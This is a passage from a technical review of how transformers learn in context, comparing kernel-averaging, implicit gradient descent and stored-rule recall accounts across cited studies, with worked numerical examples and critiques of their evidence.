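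Suppose k = 2 and the sequence ends in "A B". Earlier, C followed "A B", and E followed both "D B" and "F G". These three earlier contexts have two, one and no tokens that match "A B". With β = 1, their weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so C gets a probability of 0.67 and E gets 0.33. With β = 5, C gets 0.99. As β grows, the head approaches counting only exact matches. The head is doing kernel smoothing, with the number of matching tokens as the measure of similarity.

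The range limit is no longer absolute when the sequence begins with a special token. This token acts as an extra example that divides its weight equally among all possible tokens, so even tokens that have never appeared get some probability. D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers. In one of their settings, the rule for each context is independent of the others, so the only useful evidence is what followed earlier copies of the same context. The best possible predictor in this setting counts how often each token followed an exact match, then adds a constant to each count. The trained models with a beginning token matched this predictor. When contexts with the same ending have related rules, partial matches also help, and the trained models used those too.

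In their abstract, von Oswald and colleagues suggest that the induction head is a special case of in-context gradient descent. The induction head's first step corresponds to their copying layer and its second to the gradient step. We can check this by representing each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, so that the dot product of two tokens is 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. One gradient step from zero gives the implicit weights (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, which is a table of how often each token followed each other token. Applying these weights to token A gives the counts of the tokens that followed A.

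The claim is correct as algebra, at least for linear attention, but the gradient step does very little in this case. Different tokens have a dot product of zero, so what the model learns about one token doesn't affect its prediction for another. The same paper's introduction says that in-context gradient descent "significantly differs" from the copying mechanism of induction heads. This is compatible with the claim if induction is the limiting case in which inputs either match or have nothing in common. Outside that case, a gradient step can combine evidence from overlapping inputs and predict values that no label had.

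### Kernel regression in a language model

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, made the most direct case for averaging in a model trained on ordinary text. Their theorem starts from a simplified account of that text. They assume that a hidden Markov model produces it, meaning that an unseen state changes from one token to the next and determines which tokens are likely. Each task has its own starting state. A matrix T_x records how the tokens of a text x affect the probabilities of the hidden states, and the kernel compares two texts through these matrices:

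K(x, x′) = vec(T_x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ vec(T_x′)

Here vec lists the entries of a matrix as a vector, and Σ is the covariance of these vectors in the training text.

The theorem compares kernel regression with Bayesian prediction, which weights every possible task by how well it explains the prompt. With n independent examples of one task, the gap between the two predictions is at most a constant plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The constant depends on how much the task's text differs from the training text, and more examples don't reduce it. The theorem also assumes that the separator after each example signals a fresh start, and that any two tasks produce sufficiently different text.

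Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem describes an ideal Bayesian predictor, not a transformer. Han and colleagues argue that kernel regression is the more plausible method for a transformer because direct Bayesian calculation requires about 2n matrix multiplications in a row, more than a fixed number of layers can perform, whereas one attention layer could do the kernel step. The argument isn't conclusive because multiplying the matrices in pairs would need far fewer rounds.

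The kernel also differs from the one in softmax attention because it is a dot product and can be negative. Han and colleagues call the correspondence a "loose analogy". Their 2023 proof divides the sum by n rather than by the total of the kernel scores. The result has the same form as the preconditioned gradient step of a single linear attention layer, with vec(T_x) as the input and Σ⁻¹ as the preconditioner, so the proof fits the learning description as well as it fits averaging.

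Their experiments used GPT-J 6B, an open language model with 6 billion weights, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Some of the attention from the last token went to the labels of the context examples, as the account predicts. The researchers then tested each of the model's 448 heads separately. They weighted each example's label by the head's highest attention weight within that example, then chose the label with the larger total. The best head, in layer 17, matched the model's output 89.2% of the time and the true label 86.4% of the time. The paper reports the model's own accuracy as 89.6% in the text but 80.5% in a later table for the same task.

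Picking the best of 448 heads makes the match look stronger than it is, because the chosen head scores well partly by chance. Chance alone can't explain an 89.2% match, since the best of 448 random guessers would rarely match more than 60% on several hundred sentences with two possible labels. But when Han and colleagues used the same head for six tasks, the match with the model's output on Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, fell from 83.6% to 71.4%. A fairer test would choose the head using some sentences and measure the match on others.

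A larger problem is that the averaged labels could match the output without producing it. By layer 17, the model may already have classified a review as positive, and the head may attend to positive labels as a result. Switching off the head or changing its attention would help test whether the averaging affects the output.

The results on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, raise a further doubt. Averaging with the best head's weights reportedly reached 97.4% accuracy, while the model itself scored 38.3%. If both were scored on the same test cases, they could agree on at most 41% of them, but a separate table lists 62.8% agreement for the best head. At least one of these figures must be wrong, or they must come from different test cases.

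The experiments give clearer evidence about what kind of similarity the heads measure. Han and colleagues gave the model each text on its own, then compared its next-token predictions for each pair of texts. Attention weights correlated with the similarity of these predictions, weakly overall but most clearly in the heads that reconstructed the output well. On SST-2, kernel regression scored 78.9% with the best head's attention weights, but only 50.3% and 52.3% with similarities from two standard sentence encoders. If GPT-J does average labels, it averages over texts that it already treats as similar, and its performance depends mostly on the layers that make them similar.

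Kernel regression also explains some known behaviour, such as the benefit of choosing context examples that resemble the test input. Han and colleagues concede that it doesn't explain why models can tolerate random labels, or why the order of the examples matters, since a kernel sum ignores order. They suggest that language models also rely on other cues in the prompt.

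## Do language models trained on text learn in context by gradient descent?

In December 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that in-context learning in language models is implicit fine-tuning, in which the model behaves as if it had been trained further on the examples in its prompt.

This is a stronger claim than the one about small models. Von Oswald and colleagues found a gradient step in a layer they had trained only on regression problems, and the step changed the implicit weights of a small linear model. Dai and colleagues studied models trained only to continue text, and they describe an update to the language model itself.

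### Reading attention as a weight update

Consider one attention head as it processes the last token of the prompt. It draws on the tokens of the test input and on the tokens of the context examples. Let X contain the representations of the test input's tokens as columns, and let X′ contain those of the example tokens. W_V and W_K are the trained matrices that produce values and keys. Dai and colleagues drop the softmax and the division by √d, so the output becomes a plain sum over all tokens, and the sum splits in two:

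W_V X(W_K X)ᵀq + W_V X′(W_K X′)ᵀq = (W₀ + ΔW)q

The first part, W₀q, is what the simplified head would output with no examples. The second part, ΔWq, comes from the examples, where ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ has one term for each example token.

This ΔW has the same form as the weight change Σₜ eₜxₜᵀ in Irie and colleagues' formula for a layer trained by gradient descent. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the values vᵢ as if they were the error signals eₜ and call them "meta-gradients".

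The form of ΔW alone doesn't justify calling vᵢ an error signal. An error signal measures how far an output was from its target, whereas vᵢ is a trained matrix multiplied by a token's representation. A prompt full of poetry would also produce a ΔW, and so would a model with random weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built layer, the value matrix computes w₀·x − y, so its values are errors. Dai and colleagues don't show that a language model's value matrices compute anything similar.

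Softmax also breaks the clean split between the original output and what the examples add, because all the tokens share one denominator. Suppose the exponentials of the scores add up to 4 for the test input's tokens and to 12 for the example tokens. The weights on the test input's tokens sum to 1 without the examples, but to 0.25 with them. The examples therefore shrink the original output to a quarter of its size and also add their own contribution. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way than their simplified version.

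### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends mainly on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models from Facebook's fairseq library, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks. In SST-2 and MR, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and in SST-5 it gives them one of five grades. In Subj it separates subjective from objective sentences, in AGNews it sorts news stories by topic, and in CB it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

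For each task, they gave the model up to 32 examples in its prompt. They then fine-tuned a copy on the same examples, in the same order and with the same wording. To keep the two methods comparable, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once. They tried seven random selections of examples for prompting and at least 36 learning rates for fine-tuning, and kept the selection and the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy.

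| What they compared | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Changes in attention output (cosine similarity) | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention scores within the test input (cosine similarity) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the example tokens by attention (Kendall correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

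A "correction" is a test input that the original model got wrong without examples and the fine-tuned model got right. The high percentages in the first row don't by themselves show that prompting resembles fine-tuning, because a model that answered every question correctly would score 100% however it worked. On SST-2, the smaller model got 29.5% of the answers wrong without examples and only 7.3% wrong with them, so prompting must have fixed at least 75% of the original errors. The inputs that fine-tuning fixed were probably among the easier ones, so prompting's score of 91.8% on them isn't surprising.

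If prompting is implicit fine-tuning, it works much better than explicit fine-tuning on the same examples, which is awkward for the theory. Averaged over the six tasks, the smaller model was right about 55% of the time without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt. On SST-5, fine-tuning did not beat the original model at any of the first 36 learning rates. A finer search raised accuracy only from 39.3% to 39.5%, while prompting reached 45.0%.

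Dai and colleagues also used their theory to design a new kind of attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which adds a fading average of past gradients to each step. They reasoned that if values are gradients, adding a fading average of past values should improve attention. In a model with 350 million weights, this raised average in-context accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The improvement is weak evidence for the theory, because the change also makes the model rely more on recent tokens. As they point out, earlier work had already found that this helps language modelling.

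### Untrained models score well too

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured changes in attention output. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length one before subtracting the output without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

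Suppose the output without examples is (1, 0, 0). Prompting adds (0, √3, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, √3), so the two changes are perpendicular and their cosine similarity should be zero. The new outputs both have length 2, and rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting (1, 0, 0) leaves both changes with a first component of −0.5, which raises their similarity to 0.25. That is higher than the averages Dai and colleagues reported, though smaller changes produce a smaller effect. Without the rescaling, the average similarity in Deutch and colleagues' experiments fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

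They also corrected the measure for attention scores so that it compares the changes in the scores instead of the scores themselves. Then they ran both measures on a model with random weights, which has no ability to learn in context:

| Similarity of prompting and fine-tuning | SST-2 | SST-5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
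| Attention output, untrained model | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention output, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one on four of the five tasks. A second baseline, which kept the trained word representations but randomised the rest, did even better on MR and Subj, scoring 0.24 and 0.20. These similarities can't come from a learning algorithm that the model acquired in training. They may arise because both procedures process the same text and so move the output towards directions that the text contains.

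The result for attention scores is less clear. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one on SST-2, SST-5 and Subj, by a wide margin on SST-5, so Deutch and colleagues' general claim that untrained models do at least as well is too strong. On some tasks, something in the trained model does make in-context learning and gradient descent shift attention in similar ways.

### Gradients come from higher layers

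Deutch and colleagues' second objection is that information flows differently in fine-tuning and in a forward pass. Suppose we fine-tune layer 3 of a 24-layer model. The gradient for layer 3 starts from the error at the final output and passes back through layers 24 to 4, so it depends on all of them. But in a forward pass, layer 3 receives information only from layers 1 and 2, so it can't use an error that is computed after layer 24. A forward pass therefore can't carry out ordinary fine-tuning of the model's own layers, except perhaps approximately.

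This objection doesn't apply to the small-model results, where the gradient is that of a linear model and a single layer can compute it. Deutch and colleagues point out that the two lines of work use "gradient descent" to mean very different things, and they criticize only the claim about the whole language model.

They then tried a version of gradient descent that a forward pass could more plausibly imitate. It treats each layer as if it were the last, converting the layer's attention output directly into a prediction for the next token and using the prediction's error to update only that layer. No information passes back from higher layers.

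Averaged over six tasks, this change raised the similarity to prompting from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention output and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. On AGNews, however, it did worse than ordinary gradient descent by both measures. The layer-by-layer version also produced larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out that these, rather than the direction of information flow, caused the higher scores. Even a similarity of 0.167 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees between the layer-by-layer version's effect on attention output and that of prompting.

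*In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm* (2024) offers a theoretical defence of the layer-by-layer view. It argues that one attention layer without softmax is equivalent to one gradient step on a specific dataset, and that a stack of layers resembles training one layer at a time. It also covers the mask that language models use, which many earlier proofs ignore. The result is more general because it needs no assumptions about the model's weights. But the equivalence therefore holds even for random weights, so it can't explain why only trained models learn well from their prompts.

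### Objections to the hand-built weights

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenge both the evidence from small models and the claim about language models. They distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by training on ordinary text do so on any well-defined task. They argue that evidence for the first hypothesis does not support the second.

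Their strongest argument is that the small models were trained directly to predict labels from examples, whereas a language model's training text contains few lists of inputs and labels and rarely marks where one task ends and another begins. Training a model directly to fit examples may well produce a fitting algorithm that training on ordinary text wouldn't.

Shen and colleagues also compared the matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction with those in LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. If the construction were scaled up to LLaMA-7B's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero. LLaMA-7B's actual key and query matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

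This objection is weaker than it looks, because the number of zeros in a matrix depends on how the model arranges its information. The matrix [1 0; 0 0] keeps the first entry of a vector and deletes the second. If we rotate the representation by 45 degrees, the same operation becomes [½ ½; ½ ½], which has no zeros. A language model need not keep inputs and labels in separate entries, so it could carry out the construction with dense matrices.

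Shen and colleagues also observe that GPT-J's accuracy with eight examples hardly changed between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps, although its weights kept changing. They correctly conclude that a proof for one particular set of weights isn't enough. But the same reply applies here, since many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

They also ask how a model could learn the factor η/n in the construction, since the number of examples n changes from prompt to prompt. A fixed matrix can't contain the right factor for every n. This is less of a problem for softmax attention, because its denominator grows with n.

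### Does the order of the examples matter?

Shen and colleagues argue that if in-context learning and gradient descent were the same procedure, they would be equally sensitive to the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. Language models, however, are sensitive to the order of the examples in their prompts.

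To test this, they prompted LLaMA-7B with eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and measured how much the next-token probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the examples in different orders, using ordinary gradient descent and two variants that can process the examples in small batches. The probabilities varied much more with prompting than with any of the fine-tuning methods. They found the same pattern in GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

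Deutch and colleagues reply that we can easily remove the discrepancy by applying gradient descent to one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. The toy problem (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 3, (1, 2) → shows that the prediction then depends on the order of the examples. Starting from zero weights, we take one step on each example with η = 0.5 and the loss ½(w·x − y)². If the first example comes first, the weights become (1, 0) and then (2, 1), which give a prediction of 4. If the second comes first, they become (1.5, 1.5) and then (1.75, 1.5), which give a prediction of 4.75.

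Shen and colleagues did include such variants, but they trained for 200 passes through the examples and measured the effect of order every 20 passes. In the toy problem, the gap of 0.75 after one pass falls to about 0.003 after 20. They also found that sensitivity to order declines as fine-tuning continues. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about a model that processes each example only once, which is the case most like a forward pass.

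Order sensitivity is also a poor reason to prefer the retrieval description, since kernel sums don't depend on order either, as Han and colleagues concede for their account of GPT-J. Order sensitivity does rule out any exact account in which the examples contribute symmetrically. A language model's mask already breaks that symmetry, since the representation of the fifth example can reflect the first four but not the sixth. If layers took gradient steps on such representations, their output would probably depend on order too.

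### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues next compared the two procedures' predictions. They used LLaMA-7B on AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE (another task about whether one sentence follows from another), with one, two, four or eight examples. In one version they fine-tuned the whole model. In two others they changed only the value matrix of a single layer, near the middle in one and near the top in the other, because earlier work suggested the implicit weights might be there.

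They compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. The token lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders were much more similar than the lists from a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. Prompting was also usually more accurate, and it improved faster as they added examples. With eight examples, fine-tuned accuracy was 42% on AGNews, 39% on CB, 49% on SST-2 and 36% on RTE. With 512 examples, it rose to 69%, 72%, 75% and 65%, which they describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

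Shen and colleagues used a stricter test of fine-tuned models than Dai and colleagues did. They counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the entire vocabulary. A model could give the right label a higher probability than the wrong one and still fail because it gave an irrelevant word a higher probability. Dai and colleagues chose only among the permitted labels.

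Shen and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and amounts of training, and found that the token lists of most pairs had little overlap. The low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning therefore can't show that prompting uses a different kind of algorithm, although it does show that prompting is not the same as any of the fine-tuning runs they tried.

Their experiments don't rule out a more limited hypothesis, in which a few layers fit a small implicit model. They acknowledge that they couldn't search every subset of the weights for one that behaves like prompting, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis. Given the combined evidence, the universal version looks very unlikely, but the limited version remains largely untested in language models.

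### Replacing a prompt with a change of weights

A newer approach starts from an exact equation instead of a similarity score. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that we can remove the context from a transformer block and get the same output by changing the weights of its feed-forward part. The proof covers softmax, multiple attention heads and any kind of prompt.

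In the simplest version, the attention output goes straight into the first matrix W of the feed-forward part. Let a be the attention output for the test token without the context, and let a_C be the output with it. The block produces the same result in both cases if the changed matrix, applied to a, gives what the original matrix gives for a_C:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, or ΔWa = W(a_C − a)

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

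ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works for any nonzero a because aᵀa = ‖a‖², so multiplying ΔW by a gives exactly W(a_C − a). ΔW has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row, aᵀ.

For example, suppose the test token has the value vector (1, 1) and the context is one token with the value vector (3, 5). Attention returns a = (1, 1) without the context. With the context, it gives each token a weight of ½ and returns a_C = (2, 3). Let W = [1 1; 0 2].

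1. The context changes the attention output by a_C − a = (1, 2).
2. Multiplying this change by W gives (3, 4).
3. Multiplying the column (3, 4) by the row (1, 1) and dividing by ‖a‖² = 2 gives ΔW = [1.5 1.5; 2 2].
4. The new matrix is W + ΔW = [2.5 2.5; 2 4]. Applied to (1, 1), it gives (5, 6).
5. The original matrix applied to (2, 3) also gives (5, 6).

The rest of the feed-forward part receives the same numbers in both cases, so its output is the same. The change also does not alter W's effect on perpendicular inputs such as (1, −1).

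Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes ΔW. They call the update implicit because it belongs to a different calculation that would have produced the same output. Their equation holds even if the context is unhelpful or the model is untrained. If a misleading prompt made the model's answer worse, the equation would also describe that change as a weight update.

Real transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention output around the feed-forward part and adds it to the result. Changing W doesn't affect the skip connection, so we also have to change a bias, a vector that the feed-forward part adds at the end. In the example, the bias would have to increase by (1, 2).

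In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended the theorem to every token position and every block, with the layer normalisation and skip connections that standard transformers use. Their formula replaces a and a_C with the full input to the feed-forward part, without and with the context respectively. Each token position needs its own weight change, which still has rank one. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modelled on Gemma, Google's family of open models, by changing several sets of feed-forward parameters.

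### Is the implicit update a gradient step?

Dherin and colleagues also compute the update ΔW for the first context token, then for the first two, and so on, which gives a sequence of weight matrices. They show that each change from one matrix to the next is a gradient step on some loss.

The loss here is a linear function of the weights, and it changes with every token. A linear loss has the same slope everywhere and no minimum, so it doesn't define a best fit to the examples. Any sequence of matrices follows gradient descent on some sequence of linear losses, because we can choose each loss to have the slope that produces the next matrix. Dherin and colleagues say this too, but they think the interesting part is the gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

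In the special case of linear attention with weights close to those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, they show that the complete update is one gradient step on the squared error of the examples. Their evidence for softmax attention is an experiment. They took a transformer trained on linear regression, fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the examples in a prompt, and compared the result with the implicit update. The error fell in a similar way for both, and the two updates pointed in similar directions.

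This is better evidence of learning than the equation itself, since the equation would also hold for updates that didn't reduce the error. But the model had been trained to solve regression problems from examples, so Shen and colleagues' objection about training applies. Another experiment replaced attention with a recurrent layer, which reads the prompt one token at a time. The theorem still holds there, but the implicit updates didn't converge as the prompt grew, so the exact equivalence holds whether or not a model learns well in context.

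### An update that works only once

The formula for ΔW contains a and a_C, which both depend on the test input. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the context stays the same but the test token has the value vector (1, 0). If attention again gives each token a weight of ½, it returns (2, 2.5), and the required change is [3.5 0; 5 0]. The earlier change, [1.5 1.5; 2 2], would give (2.5, 2) at the next stage instead of the correct value, (4.5, 5).

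A different matrix, [3.5 −0.5; 5 −1], works for both test inputs but fails on a third. For a test token with the value (0, 1), it adds (−0.5, −1), whereas the context would have added (3.5, 4).

If attention always gave the context the same weight, we could solve this problem by also changing the bias of the first feed-forward layer. Adding −½W to the weights and (4, 5) to the bias would then be correct for every test input. But softmax attention weights depend on how well the test token's query matches each key, so the mixture of context and test token changes with the test input. In general, no fixed change to the feed-forward weights and biases can reproduce its effect exactly.

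Whether such an update counts as learning depends on what we want the word to explain. We usually expect someone who has learned from examples to handle new cases without looking at the examples again. Fine-tuning has this property because the model uses the same weights for every later input. The gradient step in linear attention has it too. In the toy problem, the weights (2.5, 1.5) give the layer's prediction for any test input, so we could delete the examples once we had computed the weights.

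The exact update for a softmax block doesn't have this property. It depends on a_C, the output of attention over the entire prompt, including the test input. So we can calculate the update only after running the attention computation it is supposed to describe. For a new test input, we would have to keep the examples and repeat the calculation.

Learning arguably doesn't have to be reusable. Mitchell's broad use of the word would reasonably cover a method that fits a new model around each test input. But such a method has to keep its examples, as in the retrieval description, and it gives little support to the claim that a prompt acts like fine-tuning.

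A better defence is that one update, reused across inputs, might be approximately right. Dherin and colleagues tested this with a single-block transformer trained on linear regression. For a fixed prompt, they calculated the exact updates for up to 100 test inputs, then found the one matrix, which they call a "thought patch", that came closest to reproducing the effects of all of them. A patch fitted to only a few test inputs worked poorly on new ones. As they used more, the patched model's predictions on 100 new test inputs approached those of the model with the full prompt.

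This is the kind of evidence needed to support the learning description, because the same weight change works for inputs that weren't used to find it. But linear regression is a favourable case, since one weight vector works for every test input. A model that solves the task well must therefore behave almost as if it had a reusable update. The researchers also fitted the matrix from outside the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the model stores anything like it.

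Dherin and colleagues tested their formulas on regression models, as did Innocenti and Achour, who suggest language models as a next step. The comparisons by Dai, Deutch and Shen and their colleagues used language models, but those models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most about 7 billion weights. The results may not hold for the much larger models in use now. A useful test on such a model would fit one weight update to a prompt of labelled sentences and check how often the updated model gives the same answer as the prompted model on new sentences.

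## Does the model work out a new rule or recall one from its training?

Suppose a model continues the toy prompt (1, 0) → 2, (1, 1) → 3, (1, 2) → with the right answer, 4. It can't have averaged the labels, because 4 is larger than both. It may have fitted a new rule to the examples. But if the rule w = (2, 1) came up often in training, the model may instead have stored it in its weights and used the examples only to choose which stored rule to apply.

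"Lookup" can therefore mean two things. An attention head can look up examples in the prompt, as an induction head does, and this works even for tasks that were not in the training data. A model can also look up a whole rule stored in its weights. Only the second kind resembles Block's machine, whose list of replies exists before the conversation starts, and the resemblance is only partial because a single stored rule gives an answer for every possible input.

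### Averaging over stored rules

To separate recall from learning, researchers train a model on a limited list of rules and test it on rules outside the list. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾ from a normal distribution. Every training prompt used one of these vectors as its rule, with new inputs and new noise of variance σ².

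The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is a Bayesian one that considers only the M rules on the list. Its weights are

w_list = Σₘ pₘw⁽ᵐ⁾, where pₘ = exp(sₘ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ) and sₘ = −(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ᵐ⁾·xⱼ)²

The score sₘ is higher when rule m fits the context examples better, and pₘ is the softmax of these scores. The predictor is therefore a softmax-weighted average, like the output of an attention head, but it averages stored rules instead of the labels in the prompt.

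The match with attention goes further. If we expand the square, the term with yⱼ² is the same for every rule, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is

(1/σ²)(w⁽ᵐ⁾·Xᵀy − ½ w⁽ᵐ⁾ᵀXᵀXw⁽ᵐ⁾)

This is a dot product between a query, which contains the entries of Xᵀy and XᵀX computed from the prompt, and a key made from rule m. The keys and values belong to the stored list, so they are the same for every prompt.

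If the rules are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each direction, the best predictor is again ridge regression, with weights (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

In the toy problem with σ² = 0.25, suppose the list contains only (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the true rule (2, 1) is missing. The rule (2, 0) is off by 1 on one label, and (1, 1) is off by 1 on both. Their scores are −2 and −4, which gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. They predict 2 and 3 for the test input, so their weighted average is 2.12, while ridge regression predicts 3.72. With more examples, ridge regression would approach 4, but no average of the two stored rules can exceed 3.

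If we add (2, 1) to the list, the first predictor gives 3.75. This is above the largest label in the prompt, even though the predictor has only recalled rules. The range test from the discussion of averaging therefore can't distinguish recalling a rule from fitting one.

Ridge regression also computes this kind of average, but over every rule in the normal distribution. Averaging over a very long list of rules drawn at random from that distribution gives nearly the same predictions. The average over every rule has a short formula, so ridge regression doesn't need to store a list.

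### How many rules does training need?

Raventós and colleagues used inputs with 8 entries, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main model had eight layers and trained on 256 prompts at each of 500,000 steps, whatever the length of the list. When the list had up to about 64 rules, the model behaved like the list-based predictor, doing as well as possible on the rules from training and badly on new ones. With longer lists, it behaved less like that predictor and more like ridge regression.

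The researchers then trained the model on more prompts per rule, using larger batches or longer training. With up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules, this encouraged memorisation, as expected. With 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rules or more, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, so the threshold lies between these two numbers. In the standard run with 32,768 rules, the model had already trained on about 3,900 prompts per rule, and the list-based predictor would still have had a lower training loss.

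The same change appears in a test on mixtures of two stored rules. At the halfway point between the two, a model trained on 32 rules did as badly as the list-based predictor. A model trained on 1,024 rules did better but fell short of ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

Imprecise memory of the training rules can't fully explain the transformer's success on new ones. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by building a predictor that blurs each stored rule so that it also covers its neighbours. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on new rules, and the transformer still did better.

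The threshold depends on the model and the task. For a smaller model with four layers, it fell between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Weight decay, which pushes a model's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold. It roughly doubled each time the number of input entries doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. A list that covered the space of possible rules would have to grow exponentially with the number of entries, so the transformer needs far fewer rules than the list-based predictor does.

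In 20 dimensions, Garg and colleagues' model did well on new rules after training on only 10,000. The threshold could still be higher than that, because a model below the threshold can approach ridge regression early in training and move away from it later, and they trained on only a quarter as many prompts.

The effect of more varied training also depends on the kind of learner. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that uses a kernel with one that learns its own features. Greater variety helps both on new tasks, but the kernel learner becomes less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature learner mainly just improves on new ones. The number of tasks is only one measure of variety. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures variety by the low-dimensional subspaces that the training tasks occupy, and shows that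 enough of it lets a model handle tasks that had zero probability in training.

### Two circuits for the same task

Raventós and colleagues compared predictions, which does not show how the model computes them. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the computation inside a small transformer. Their task uses Markov chains with 10 states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A transition matrix lists these probabilities. The researchers drew K matrices at random, generated each training sequence from one of them, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state.

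During training, the model goes through phases in which it follows one of four strategies:

| | From single states | From pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | predicts each state as often as it has occurred in the sequence | predicts the states that have followed the current one in the sequence |
| Memorising | uses state frequencies to identify a stored chain | uses pair frequencies to identify a stored chain |

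Memorising has an advantage on familiar chains because it needs less evidence. Suppose, in a simpler case with two states, A and B, that B always leads back to A and the model has stored two chains, one in which A leads to B with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After the sequence A B A B A, the memorising predictor weights the chains in the ratio 0.81 to 0.01, so it predicts B with probability 0.89. A generalising predictor that adds one to each count gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75. If the true probability is 0.9, the memorising predictor is nearly right after two observations. But on a long sequence from a new chain with a probability of 0.5, the generalising predictor would approach 0.5, while the memorising one would usually stay close to 0.9 or 0.1.

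For pair statistics, Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each strategy. The generalising circuit is an induction head, which averages over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. They call the memorising circuit a task recognition head. It works in four steps:

1. The first attention layer brings each state together with the state before it.
2. The first feed-forward part turns each pair into a list of numbers, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
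3. The second attention layer averages these lists over the whole sequence, φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ). The result is a "task vector" that indicates which chain produced the sequence.
4. The second feed-forward part combines φ with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state.

In this circuit, attention only collects evidence about the chain, and the transition probabilities come from the trained weights. The function λ has to be nonlinear, because averaging linear representations would keep the frequencies of single states but lose the information about pairs.

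To test this account, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from chain A. The model then predicted according to B's transition matrix, even though every state in its prompt came from A. This is strong evidence of recall, because changing the task vector changed which stored rule the model used.

The same circuit can also generalise. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that averages pairs and can't form an induction head. When they trained it on very many chains, it came close to the best generalising predictor if φ had room for about 100 numbers, the number in a 10 × 10 transition matrix. When they trained it on few chains, it memorised them, even if φ had enough room. So a task vector in a model doesn't prove that the model is recalling a stored rule.

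### Why generalisation can appear and then fade

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, models with almost any number of chains began by generalising from single states. What happened next depended on K:

- **Fewer than about 94 chains:** the model memorised, first from single states and then gradually from pairs.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000 chains:** an induction head formed suddenly and the model generalised to new chains, but with enough training the memorising circuit took over.
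- **More than about 7,000 chains:** the researchers expect the model to keep generalising however long training lasts.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. An induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the value of K, while memorising takes longer with more chains. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, so training improves it further and gives the other circuit a weaker signal. Near 94 chains, runs that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or never formed one.

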